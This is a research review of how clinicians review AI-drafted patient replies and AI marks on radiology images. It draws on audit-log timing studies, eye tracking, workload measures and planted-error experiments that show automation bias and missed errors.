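In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) measured read time from when a physician selected a message until the physician clicked "reply", "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Reply time ran from that click until the physician sent the reply. If a physician selected a message more than once, read time started at the latest selection.

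The two periods are less distinct than their names suggest, because a clinician can check a draft before clicking "start with draft" or while editing it. The verification burden can therefore fall in either period. The table shows a hypothetical reply in which a doctor checks a blood test and then takes a phone call.

| Time | Entry in the log | What the doctor is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 12:04:00 | Selects the message | Reading the question and the draft |
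| 12:04:40 | Opens test results | Checking the latest potassium level |
| 12:05:50 | Selects the message again | Rereading the draft |
| 12:06:00 | Clicks "start with draft" | Correcting a sentence |
| 12:06:20 | None | Talking on the phone for two minutes |
| 12:08:20 | None | Finishing the correction |
| 12:08:50 | Sends the reply | |

The doctor worked on this message for 170 seconds, 120 before starting the reply and 50 afterwards. By the definitions above, read time was 10 seconds and reply time was 170. Their total of 180 seconds is nearly right only because it omits 110 seconds of checking but includes the 120-second phone call, and the two errors almost cancel out. A researcher who looked at the two times separately would conclude that the doctor barely read the draft and then spent a long time editing it.

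Other definitions would give different times. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found that software vendors' measures count inbox time only while the clinician is on an inbox screen, so they would leave out the 70 seconds spent on the potassium result. Some researchers instead count all the time between opening a message and answering it.

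Researchers also have to decide how to treat gaps between entries. A doctor who doesn't click for three minutes could be reading closely or could have left the room with the window open, and the log looks the same either way. Epic, a large vendor, counts time as active only while clicks or keystrokes come less than five seconds apart. Its competitor Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds, and researchers who set their own limits have chosen anything from 30 seconds to five minutes.

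Under the five-second rule, a doctor who reads a draft for 40 seconds without touching the keyboard or mouse adds almost nothing to the total. A strict limit therefore makes careful and careless reviewers look more alike, while a loose limit counts time away from the computer as reading. Rule and colleagues found warnings in 17 articles that current measures may underestimate use of the record, and in six that they may overestimate it.

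Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source. The time stamps seem accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared the log with times noted by researchers who observed 101 visits, and found only small differences. But a time stamp that shows when a doctor opened a message doesn't show what the doctor did for the next minute.

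### Why researchers use medians and logarithms

Most messages take seconds to read, but a few take many minutes. Suppose a doctor's read times for five messages are 10, 15, 25, 40 and 600 seconds. The mean is 138 seconds, even though four of the five took 40 seconds or less. The median, the middle value, is 25 seconds and would stay the same if the longest time were an hour.

Medians are awkward to use when a study has to allow for differences between physicians and changes over time, so researchers often model the logarithm of each time instead. This pulls in the long values and turns differences into percentages. In simplified form, the model that Tai-Seale and colleagues used for the combined groups is:

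$$\ln T_{ij} = a_g + b_p + \delta D + u_i + e_{ij}$$

T is the time physician i spent on message j, a and b adjust for the physician's study group (g) and the study period (p), u is the physician's usual pace, and e is leftover variation. D is 1 when the physician had access to drafts and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time associated with having drafts is 100(exp(δ) − 1), so a δ of 0.197 means 21.8% more time.

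This kind of model describes a typical message, but a hospital manager may need to know the total time. Suppose drafts lengthen nine short messages from 20 seconds to 26 each and shorten one long message from 600 seconds to 450. A log model would show an increase of about 23%, although the doctor's total time would fall by 12%, from 780 seconds to 684. To estimate staff hours, researchers also need the total or the mean, even though a few message windows left open can distort both.

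### The first trials

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran their trial at UC San Diego Health in the summer of 2023. Fifty-two primary care physicians volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to get draft replies immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. They also followed 70 physicians who had not volunteered and did not get drafts. They planned the trial to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages.

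Across 10,679 replies, physicians' read time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) when they had AI drafts. Reply time did not change reliably (it fell by 5.9%, with an interval from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise), and replies were 17.9% longer. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians needed extra time to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and perhaps to look for made-up content.

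The changes amount to only a few seconds. Before it received drafts, the group that got them first had a median read time of 26 seconds and a median reply time of 70 seconds. Applying the percentage changes to those medians gives about six more seconds of reading and about four fewer seconds of replying.

The rise in read time is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. In the group that waited for drafts, the median rose from 25 seconds to 29 before the drafts arrived and then to 32 afterward, so more than half of the increase had some other cause. The model adjusts for changes that affect every group, but this may not fully account for the earlier rise, because the median among physicians who never got drafts rose only from 21 seconds to 23.

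An example from the trial shows how the work of reading a draft can outweigh the help it gives. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the AI drafted a 103-word reply that raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee, wrote new advice against an X-ray before an examination, and sent a 59-word reply.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared five weeks in which 162 Stanford clinicians had AI drafts with an earlier five weeks without them. The study had no control group. When a draft was available, clinicians used it 20% of the time on average. The mean time per clinician from last opening a message to sending the reply rose by 11.8 seconds, but the increase was not statistically significant. Neither reading nor writing time changed reliably.

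The reported spread implies a 95% interval from about 6 seconds faster to 29 seconds slower. A large average saving is therefore unlikely, but little can be inferred from it about the drafts clinicians used, because they started only 11% of their replies from a draft (fewer than nine of about 79 each). Even if every used draft had saved a minute, the average reply would have been only about 6.5 seconds faster, too little for this study to detect reliably.

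Garcia and colleagues discarded times above 3,000 seconds (50 minutes). If a clinician left one message open for 40 minutes, that time would stay in the data and raise the clinician's mean across 60 replies by about 40 seconds. They also fitted a model to the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very long times, and again found no significant change.

The questionnaire results were very different. Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, the task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 on a 100-point scale. Clinicians used the software for about one reply in nine, yet this fall was larger than the 10 points in Lukac's randomised trial of ambient scribes.

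### Reading more and typing less

Later researchers compared individual replies that clinicians started from a draft with replies they started from a blank page. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. Clinicians started from the draft for 58% of replies, but in most of those they kept less than a tenth of the draft's wording.

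| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median before starting the reply | Median writing time | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least a tenth kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than a tenth kept | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who made substantial use of a draft spent 19 seconds longer before starting to write and 14 seconds less writing than those who began with a blank page, and total time did not differ significantly. (The times are medians, so the parts do not add up to the totals.) Clinicians who began with the draft and then replaced most of it took the longest. This is expected if review time is the time spent reading the draft plus the time spent writing, since they read the draft and still did most of the writing.

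Clinicians chose when to use the draft, so these figures do not show what would happen if the same clinician answered the same message both ways. Those who clicked on a blank page after 34 seconds may have had easy questions, or may have learned to ignore the drafts. Replies that made real use of a draft were also longer, with a median of 54 words compared with 34, so clinicians produced more text in the same time, which is a gain only if patients wanted longer replies.

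The researchers excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading time or six minutes of writing time because they suspected that the clinician had been interrupted. Each cutoff removed about 4% of messages. Some of these messages may have been difficult to answer, and a good draft could have helped most with those.

Ambient scribes may have shifted work in a similar way. According to Mass General Brigham, adopters in Rotenstein's study spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation but only 13 fewer minutes in the health record overall. About three of the minutes saved may therefore have gone into other work in the record, which a study of note-writing alone would have missed.

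Drafts can also take up time when the clinician sends no reply. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from 75 staff at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no response, and staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% faster with a draft (a median of 331 seconds against 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*), but staff took slightly more steps in the inbox.

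TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading an unused draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message. They could not tell from the logs how often staff read those drafts, but a rough calculation shows that reading only a few could cancel the time saved. If 100 messages arrive and staff answer 20, using the draft for four of those and saving 24 seconds each time, they save 96 seconds in total. If a patient's message takes 20 seconds to read, each unused draft takes another 27, so reading four of the 96 unused drafts takes 108 seconds.

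Even the 24 seconds may overstate the benefit, because staff presumably picked the drafts that needed the least work. The obvious remedy is to draft replies only for messages likely to need one, and the researchers recommend something similar.

Time savings also vary by job. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covered 323 staff in 13 specialties and found that using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message but clinicians only 3 seconds. Support staff may answer more routine questions, where there is less to check.

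*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The log studies described here took place in 2023 and 2024, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. Better drafts should need less correction, but clinicians would still have to read them and check them against the record. In the Dutch data, the extra time was spent reading.

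### Why clinicians may feel relief without saving time

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may tire clinicians less than writing, even when it takes as long. One respondent described no longer having to translate medical thinking into language for patients, a task they had not noticed doing before. *Editing with AI* (2025) offers some direct support. Doctors answered patients' questions by writing from scratch, by editing an AI answer or by telling the AI what to change. They rated writing from scratch as the most demanding, both mentally and physically, and giving instructions as the least. When editing, they put their effort into scanning long drafts for problems, which one doctor compared to a maze.

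A second possibility is that clinicians reported relief because they expected it, and the Stanford results make this hard to dismiss. In gastroenterology and hepatology, physicians and other senior practitioners, such as nurse practitioners, used an average of only 1.1 drafts each in five weeks. Yet the 21 who answered the survey reported a fall in task load of about 16 points, even though as a group they were more likely to advise colleagues against the software than to recommend it. The five primary care nurses who responded were much more negative about the software, but they also reported a fall in task load, of about 11 points.

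It is difficult to see how a single edited message could make five weeks of work that much less demanding, although survey respondents may have used more drafts than their colleagues or found unused drafts helpful as suggestions. The fall may partly reflect a quieter month, the novelty of the project or knowing that researchers were watching. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge the last two.

Expectation cannot be the full explanation, however. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yan and colleagues in which 72% of surveyed clinicians thought that drafts could reduce cognitive load, but only 41% thought that they could cut inbox time. Clinicians who were merely enthusiastic would have had little reason to expect one benefit more than the other.

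The most worrying explanation is that clinicians feel relieved because they check drafts lightly. The flat average times don't rule this out, even though light checking should save time. So few replies started from a draft that even large savings on them would hardly have changed the Stanford average. Some clinicians may also skim while others check everything and take longer than before. One physician in the San Diego trial strongly recommended the drafts but also worried about missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload.

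Clinicians edit most of the drafts they use. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Afshar and colleagues in which only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. Scribe notes show a similar pattern. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how much they edited and found only four who accepted drafts almost unchanged. But a clinician can edit a draft and still miss an error in it, such as a wrong dose.

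The results may also differ partly because the Stanford questionnaire measured how burdensome clinicians found the health record, while the logs measured seconds per reply. A clinician could feel better about the record for many reasons unrelated to messages.

Easier editing probably accounts for some of the relief, given the ratings in *Editing with AI*. But there seems to have been too little editing at Stanford to explain most of the 14-point fall there. Clinicians may have checked the AI outputs only lightly, and neither time nor ratings can rule this out.

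### Data that would separate the explanations

Much of the confusion arises because clinicians choose which drafts to use and researchers ask about workload weeks later. A better trial would randomly assign each message to appear with or without a draft. Researchers could then use the log to compare how long similar messages take in each group, including messages that get no reply. They could also collect an effort rating after some messages and count how often the clinician opened test results or the medication list before sending a reply.

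The three explanations predict different results:

| Source of the relief | Where effort ratings should fall | Visits to the patient's record | Errors planted in drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing is easier than writing | On replies where the clinician uses the draft | About as many as without a draft | Clinicians catch most of them |
| Clinicians expect relief | Even on replies where they ignore the draft | No particular change | No particular change |
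| Clinicians check lightly | Most on replies with little checking | Fewer than without a draft | Clinicians miss many of them |

The effect of expectation is the hardest to isolate, because clinicians can see whether they have a draft. Researchers could give some clinicians a standard template with a greeting and a few stock phrases, and describe it the same way as the AI draft. If effort ratings fell as much with the template as with the AI draft, the AI's wording could not be the reason. The most direct way to test whether clinicians check drafts only lightly is to plant errors in them, as the controlled experiments on draft replies have done.

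Some of the data needed already exist. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) assembled 146,681 sets from Stanford, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a collection of similar size from a rural health system, part of an effort to compare drafts with real replies. Linking such archives to audit logs would show whether clinicians who opened the record corrected more facts, rather than tone or length, but the linked data would still lack effort ratings.

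Researchers have also tried to estimate mental load from the logs, for example by counting how often a clinician switches between tasks. Tawfik, Rule and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata*, note that few of these measures have been validated against the NASA-TLX or bodily signs such as pupil size. Screen recordings can capture some activity that the logs miss, such as scrolling without clicking. But even a complete recording would not show whether the doctor was reading a draft or thinking about the next patient.

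## Eye tracking, body signals and second tasks: where attention goes

An eye tracker can record some of the checking that computer logs miss. In a typical device, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), two infrared lights shine on the reader's eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and software calculates where on the screen the reader is looking. Researchers have used eye tracking mostly on radiologists, whose work is largely looking at a screen. Other methods estimate effort instead, from the pupils, heart, brain or speed of response to an unrelated signal.

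### What an eye tracker records

Eyes move over an image in quick jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. People take in detail almost entirely during fixations. Researchers outline an area of interest, such as a tumour or the panel that displays the AI's answer, and measure how the eyes move and pause around it.

| Measure | What it records | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
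| Time to first fixation | How long the eyes took to reach the area | How quickly it drew attention |
| Dwell time | Total time the eyes spent in the area | How closely the person examined it |
| Coverage | Share of the image that came near the point of gaze | How thorough the search was |
| Gaze switches | Moves between the AI output and the image | Whether the person compared the two |

The length of a single fixation is harder to interpret. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* describes dentists who could turn on AI labels while inspecting dental X-rays. The researchers expected longer fixations because the labels gave the dentists more to take in, but found no significant change.

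Looking at something is also different from noticing it. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* points out that eye tracking mainly captures overt attention, which moves with the eyes, and not covert attention, which people can shift while their eyes stay still. Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) note in *GazeRIB* that Kundel's work on lung nodules used gaze to reveal search errors, in which the radiologist never looks at the abnormality, and recognition errors, in which the radiologist looks but doesn't register it. Radiology researchers add decision errors, in which the radiologist examines the abnormality and wrongly dismisses it.

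### Pupils, heartbeats and brain activity

Pupils widen with mental effort, usually by a fraction of a millimetre. According to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*, they also widen with arousal and narrow in bright light or when the eyes focus on something close. *Eye-Tracking in Interpreting Studies* lists fatigue, age, medication and anxiety as other influences. Light is a particular problem for studies of AI, because a bright panel of AI output beside a dark X-ray will narrow the reader's pupils and may make the reader seem less burdened. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the screen's overall brightness the same with and without the AI.

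Kittisut and colleagues had pupil measurements from eight readers who interpreted chest X-rays with and without AI, but did not compare the readers' effort in the two conditions. They used the measurements to help train an image-reading program, giving more weight to places where readers paused for longer with wider pupils.

The interval between heartbeats tends to vary less when people concentrate. But *Lobe-wise cognitive load detection using empirical Fourier decomposition and optimized machine learning* notes that stress, breathing and blood pressure can also alter this variability. A radiologist searching hard for a cancer and one worried about being blamed for missing it could therefore produce similar readings. Physical activity, such as walking to the next patient, also changes the heartbeat.

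Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* reports that higher workload strengthens slow "theta" waves at the front of the head and weakens faster "alpha" waves further back. Researchers have used this pattern to track air traffic controllers' workload in real time during realistic simulations, and the results correlated strongly with the controllers' own ratings. However, the equipment may need frequent recalibration, and the electrodes also pick up electrical signals from blinks and muscle movements.

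The same review describes a study of people working with machines on construction tasks. A model based on EEG alone assessed workload with 72% accuracy, and adding pulse and skin measurements raised this to 86%. That might be enough to compare two ways of working over many sessions, but the model would still be wrong about one time in seven, which is too often to judge whether a particular draft was hard to check.

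Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. *Cognitive load in cyclists while navigating in traffic* recommends it for natural settings because movement disturbs it relatively little. In *Measuring cognitively demanding activities in pediatric out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, leaders of emergency teams wore the device during a simulated resuscitation of a child. The researchers still had to filter out the effects of movement, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure before they could interpret the signal. Two researchers then independently watched videos of the simulation to identify what the leader was doing whenever brain activity changed.

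A similar procedure could show which parts of reviewing an AI-drafted note, such as recalling the conversation or rewording a sentence, take the most effort. Blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond, so the method would work better for these stages than for single glances.

### Measuring the attention that is left over

In the secondary-task method, people do their main work while responding to an occasional signal, for example by pressing a pedal when they hear a tone. The more attention the main work takes up, the more slowly they should respond. A hypothetical doctor presses the pedal after 300 milliseconds when doing nothing else, 450 while typing a note and 550 while checking an AI draft. Typing adds 150 milliseconds and checking adds 250, which suggests that checking leaves less attention to spare.

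This method works only if the doctor puts checking the draft ahead of responding to the tones. A doctor who concentrates on the tones will respond quickly but read the draft badly, so researchers need to measure performance on both tasks. Responses also get faster with practice and slower with tiredness, and the tones may interrupt the checking. A light would be a worse signal because the doctor would have to look away from the draft to watch for it. Few hospitals would want to distract a doctor who is treating patients, so the method is mostly limited to simulations.

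Responses to preset signals are an established measure of workload in clinical simulations, but studies that use them on clinicians checking AI outputs are hard to find. So are studies that use heart-rate variability, EEG or near-infrared imaging. Clinicians have worn these sensors during other work, such as the operations in *Estimating cognitive workload in robot assisted surgery using time and frequency features*, but studies of AI have mostly used questionnaires and, for medical images, eye tracking.

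A doctor who signed the draft without reading it could have a low NASA-TLX score, EEG readings that suggest low workload, and quick responses to the tones in the second task. Eye tracking can at least show which parts of the draft the doctor never looked at.

### Mammograms and chest X-rays with AI marks

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (July 2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists with four to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without Transpara, a commercial AI program. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, the program gave each examination a risk category, and radiologists could switch on marks showing suspicious areas.

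Radiologists were more accurate with the program. The area under the curve, the probability that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, and specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

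Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes presented as AI output and once without. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves to imitate a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and they told the radiologists these figures. Of the 120 X-rays that showed a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box, 12 had a box in the wrong place and 12 had no box. Of the 60 X-rays without a nodule, 12 had a false box.

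The two studies agree that readers spent longer on an abnormality when they had AI. On most other measures they differ:

| Change with AI | Gommers, mammograms | Matsumoto, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | No reliable change (29.4 s to 30.8 s) | 4.9 s longer |
| Time until the eyes reached the abnormality | No reliable change (3.4 s to 3.8 s) | 1.3 s sooner |
| Time spent looking at the abnormality | 1.0 s longer | 1.3 s longer |
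| Coverage | Down from 11.1% to 9.5% of the breast | Up by 10.5 percentage points of the lung fields |

Although the average reading time in the mammography study stayed steady, radiologists spent less time than before on examinations that the program rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium-high. Most women in real screening are at low risk, so the program might save time there. But cancer is far rarer in real screening than in a test set where half the women have it, which may change how carefully radiologists search.

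The Matsumoto results are harder to interpret because all three radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. By the second session they had practised the task and seen every image once, which may have made them read faster and search less. That would exaggerate both the extra time and the extra coverage with boxes. But familiarity should also have helped them find the nodules sooner in the second session, so the boxes probably did help them find nodules faster.

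The gaze results in the table also come only from the 96 X-rays with a correct box, or 74 to 94 per radiologist after some eye-tracking data were lost. They don't show how the radiologists searched when the box was missing or wrong, but the accuracy results suggest that the correctness of the box mattered. With the boxes, all three radiologists found more of the correctly boxed nodules, but two raised more false alarms overall.

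One of the three radiologists seems to have relied heavily on the boxes. On the 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no box, this reader found eight nodules in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two readers found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes. The first reader was also the fastest, spending a median of 5.2 seconds on each correctly boxed X-ray, and covered a median of 53% of the lung fields on those images, compared with 86% and 74% for the others. That was still more than the 47% this reader covered without boxes, so a researcher who saw only the main gaze results would conclude that the boxes had made the reader more thorough. Twelve images are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why researchers need to study unmarked abnormalities separately.

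### Why coverage fell in one study and rose in the other

Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI marks depends on the type of image and the task. That may be true, but the two studies also differed in several other ways that could explain the result.

The two studies measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the breast area within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square that the eyes' path crossed or came close to, even if the eyes didn't stop there. This second measure tends to rise when people spend longer on an image, as the radiologists did with boxes.

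The mammography average also includes women without cancer, and a low risk score gives radiologists a reason to stop searching early. The average could therefore fall even if radiologists searched suspicious examinations more widely. For example, if the program raised coverage from 10% to 11% on suspicious examinations and cut it from 12% to 8% on an equal number of others, the average would fall from 11% to 9.5%, close to the real result. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because coverage fell in both examples in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, from 12.3% to 9.2% for a woman without cancer and from 8.5% to 6.3% for a woman with it.

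The marks also appeared at different times. The boxes on the chest X-rays were there from the start (concurrent reading), whereas the mammography readers chose when to switch the marks on. They looked at more of the breast before switching them on, then concentrated on the marked areas. The chest radiologists had a good reason to keep looking beyond the boxes, because the researchers had told them that the program would miss one nodule in five.

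An experiment could separate these explanations by randomising the order of the sessions, using one definition of coverage and reporting coverage separately for correct, wrong and missing marks. Until someone runs it, the opposite results are not good evidence that mammograms and chest X-rays differ.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Gommers and colleagues tested a program so accurate that it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, according to an editorial by the visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included cases that a program got wrong. Ten readers from the UK's public breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammography cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with software from the company Lunit. The software had correctly marked 26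 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 normal cases, it had put false marks on 14 and left six unmarked.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

The change in gaze was much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about one fewer in 30 seconds. It is hard to see how one fixation in 14 could account for the loss of almost half of the readers' successful detections, but the researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), say readers failed to detect the cancers because they searched less and paused less often. The fixation rate covers the whole case rather than the area around the cancer, so it can't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked and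 judged it harmless. If they mostly dismissed cancers they had seen, instructions to search the whole image would do little good.

Individual fixations also became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. The researchers' abstract and Hall report this for normal cases with false marks, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers. Correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated. This is consistent with the longer dwell times in the Gommers study, because readers can look at a tumour for longer in total without fixating more often per second or for longer each time.

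False marks did surprisingly little harm. Median specificity on the 14 normal cases that had them rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did with the AI. The software had put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps such low scores reassured readers about something that had already worried them.

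Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as in Caruso's pooled experiments on rare targets. Because every reader worked unaided first, the change could be unrelated to the AI. The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly offer a test, since readers would miss more of them if they were generally reluctant, but not if they were relying on the AI.

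Readers took a median of 25 seconds to read cases with no software marks and 34 seconds to read those with four or more. They presumably spent some of the extra nine seconds checking the marks. But the software puts more marks on images that look more suspicious, and those would probably take longer to read even without marks.

The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful product would be in practice. The 39% therefore applies only to cancers that the AI misses, not to screening as a whole. The readers also had little experience with the software. With time, they might learn to distrust it, or rely on it more if it was usually right.

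### Telling efficient reading from neglect

A radiologist who looks less at unmarked tissue may be saving effort or may be overlooking cancers, and both can happen at once. Suppose an AI marks 950 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists catch 855 of those with the marks instead of 760 without them (90% instead of 80%). For the other 50, sensitivity falls from 71% to 39%, as in the Taib study, so radiologists catch about 20 instead of 36. They would catch 79 more cancers overall, but miss 16 that they would have found without the AI. Overall accuracy would show only the improvement, so researchers also need to report accuracy for the cases that the AI got wrong.

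They also need to measure accuracy on problems that the AI does not look for. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists and medical students reported the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in their own words, on a blank form and on a form that an AI had already filled in. The four least experienced readers fixated on the X-ray for an average of 28.4 seconds when using their own words, 16.5 with the blank form and 8.8 with the AI's form. Their agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.54 with the first two methods and 0.71 with the AI's form.

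Some of this is probably efficiency, but everyone used the AI last, after seeing each X-ray twice. The AI alone scored 0.81, so readers must sometimes have replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. With both kinds of form, readers also looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. The form had no entry for a collapsed lung or a broken bone, so a reader could have missed either without affecting the score.

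More looking is not always better either. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used gaze switches between the AI's answer and the X-ray as a sign of checking. The 56 clinically trained participants judged whether X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the AI was wrong on six of 24. When it was wrong, participants who could open a card with instructions on what to check on the image switched more often and looked at the image longer than those without one.

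In *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format*, five radiologists and three residents also tended to switch their gaze more and take longer when the AI output was more complex, such as a heatmap with a graph. Yet after seeing the AI output, they changed fewer than 1% of their decisions for the worse and about 1% for the better. They may have switched more partly because they were working out what the display meant.

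Kittisut and colleagues, who appear to have used data from the same experiment, found that a typical reader's gaze covered 20.6% of the image without AI and 10.3% with it. Since decisions hardly changed, readers may have been searching more efficiently. However, they read each X-ray with AI only after reading it without AI in up to five earlier sessions, so they may have remembered where to look.

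AI may change how trainees search an image even after they stop using it. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues recorded the eye movements of six residents and six expert chest radiologists before, during and after they used an AI. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid and counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of visited squares into another. They treated similar sequences as a sign of systematic search. The experts' search patterns stayed much the same, but the residents' became less systematic with the AI and remained so after they stopped using it. A less systematic search can still find every abnormality, so the next step would be to test whether those residents miss more abnormalities when they read without the AI.

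## Controlled experiments: which errors reviewers catch

Taib and colleagues already knew which mammograms showed cancer, so they could count the cancers their readers missed. Researchers can get the same certainty with drafts, alerts and proposed diagnoses by planting errors in them. If a clinician then sends a reply that contains a planted error, the check has failed, however long it took and however demanding it felt.

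### How the method works

Researchers start with cases that have an agreed right answer. They prepare an AI output for each case, make some of the outputs wrong, and ask clinicians to handle the cases as they would at work, without telling them which outputs are wrong. They then compare each clinician's decisions with the agreed answers.

| AI output | Clinician leaves it alone | Clinician changes it |
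|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct output accepted | Still correct, or spoiled if the change introduces an error |
| Wrong | Error passed unedited | Error caught, or passed despite the editing |

Spoiled outputs matter as much as caught errors, because the balance between them determines whether review helps. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that reviewers fix, and s the share of correct outputs that they spoil, then:

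$$\text{share wrong after review} = e(1-h) + (1-e)s$$

Suppose a doctor fixes 60% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of correct ones. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong, 40 errors survive and the doctor adds 18, so review cuts the total from 100 to 58. If a better AI gets 20 wrong, 8 survive and the doctor adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 28. For this doctor, review stops reducing the number of errors once the AI's error rate falls below about 3%. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors the doctor catches are dangerous and the ones the doctor adds are trivial, so researchers need to record how serious errors are as well as count them.

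A good experiment also has clinicians review the same cases without AI. Clinicians miss problems unaided too, so only the difference between the two conditions can be attributed to the AI.

Participants in these experiments may be less careful than in practice because they know no patient will be harmed, or more careful because they know they are being watched. Researchers also decide how many errors to plant and how hard they are to find. The results are therefore a better guide to what reviewers overlook than to how often errors reach real patients.

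### Four wrong drafts among 18

Biro and colleagues published the best-known experiment on AI-drafted replies in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: one draft had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

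Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each draft that contained an error unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place. Editing rates are therefore a poor way for a hospital to monitor how well physicians review drafts.

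At least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed the misspelt medicine, although it was visible on the screen and might be expected to be easier to catch than a missed diagnosis. The experiment can't establish which kinds of error are hardest to find, because it had only one example of each mistake and, with 20 physicians, a miss rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%.

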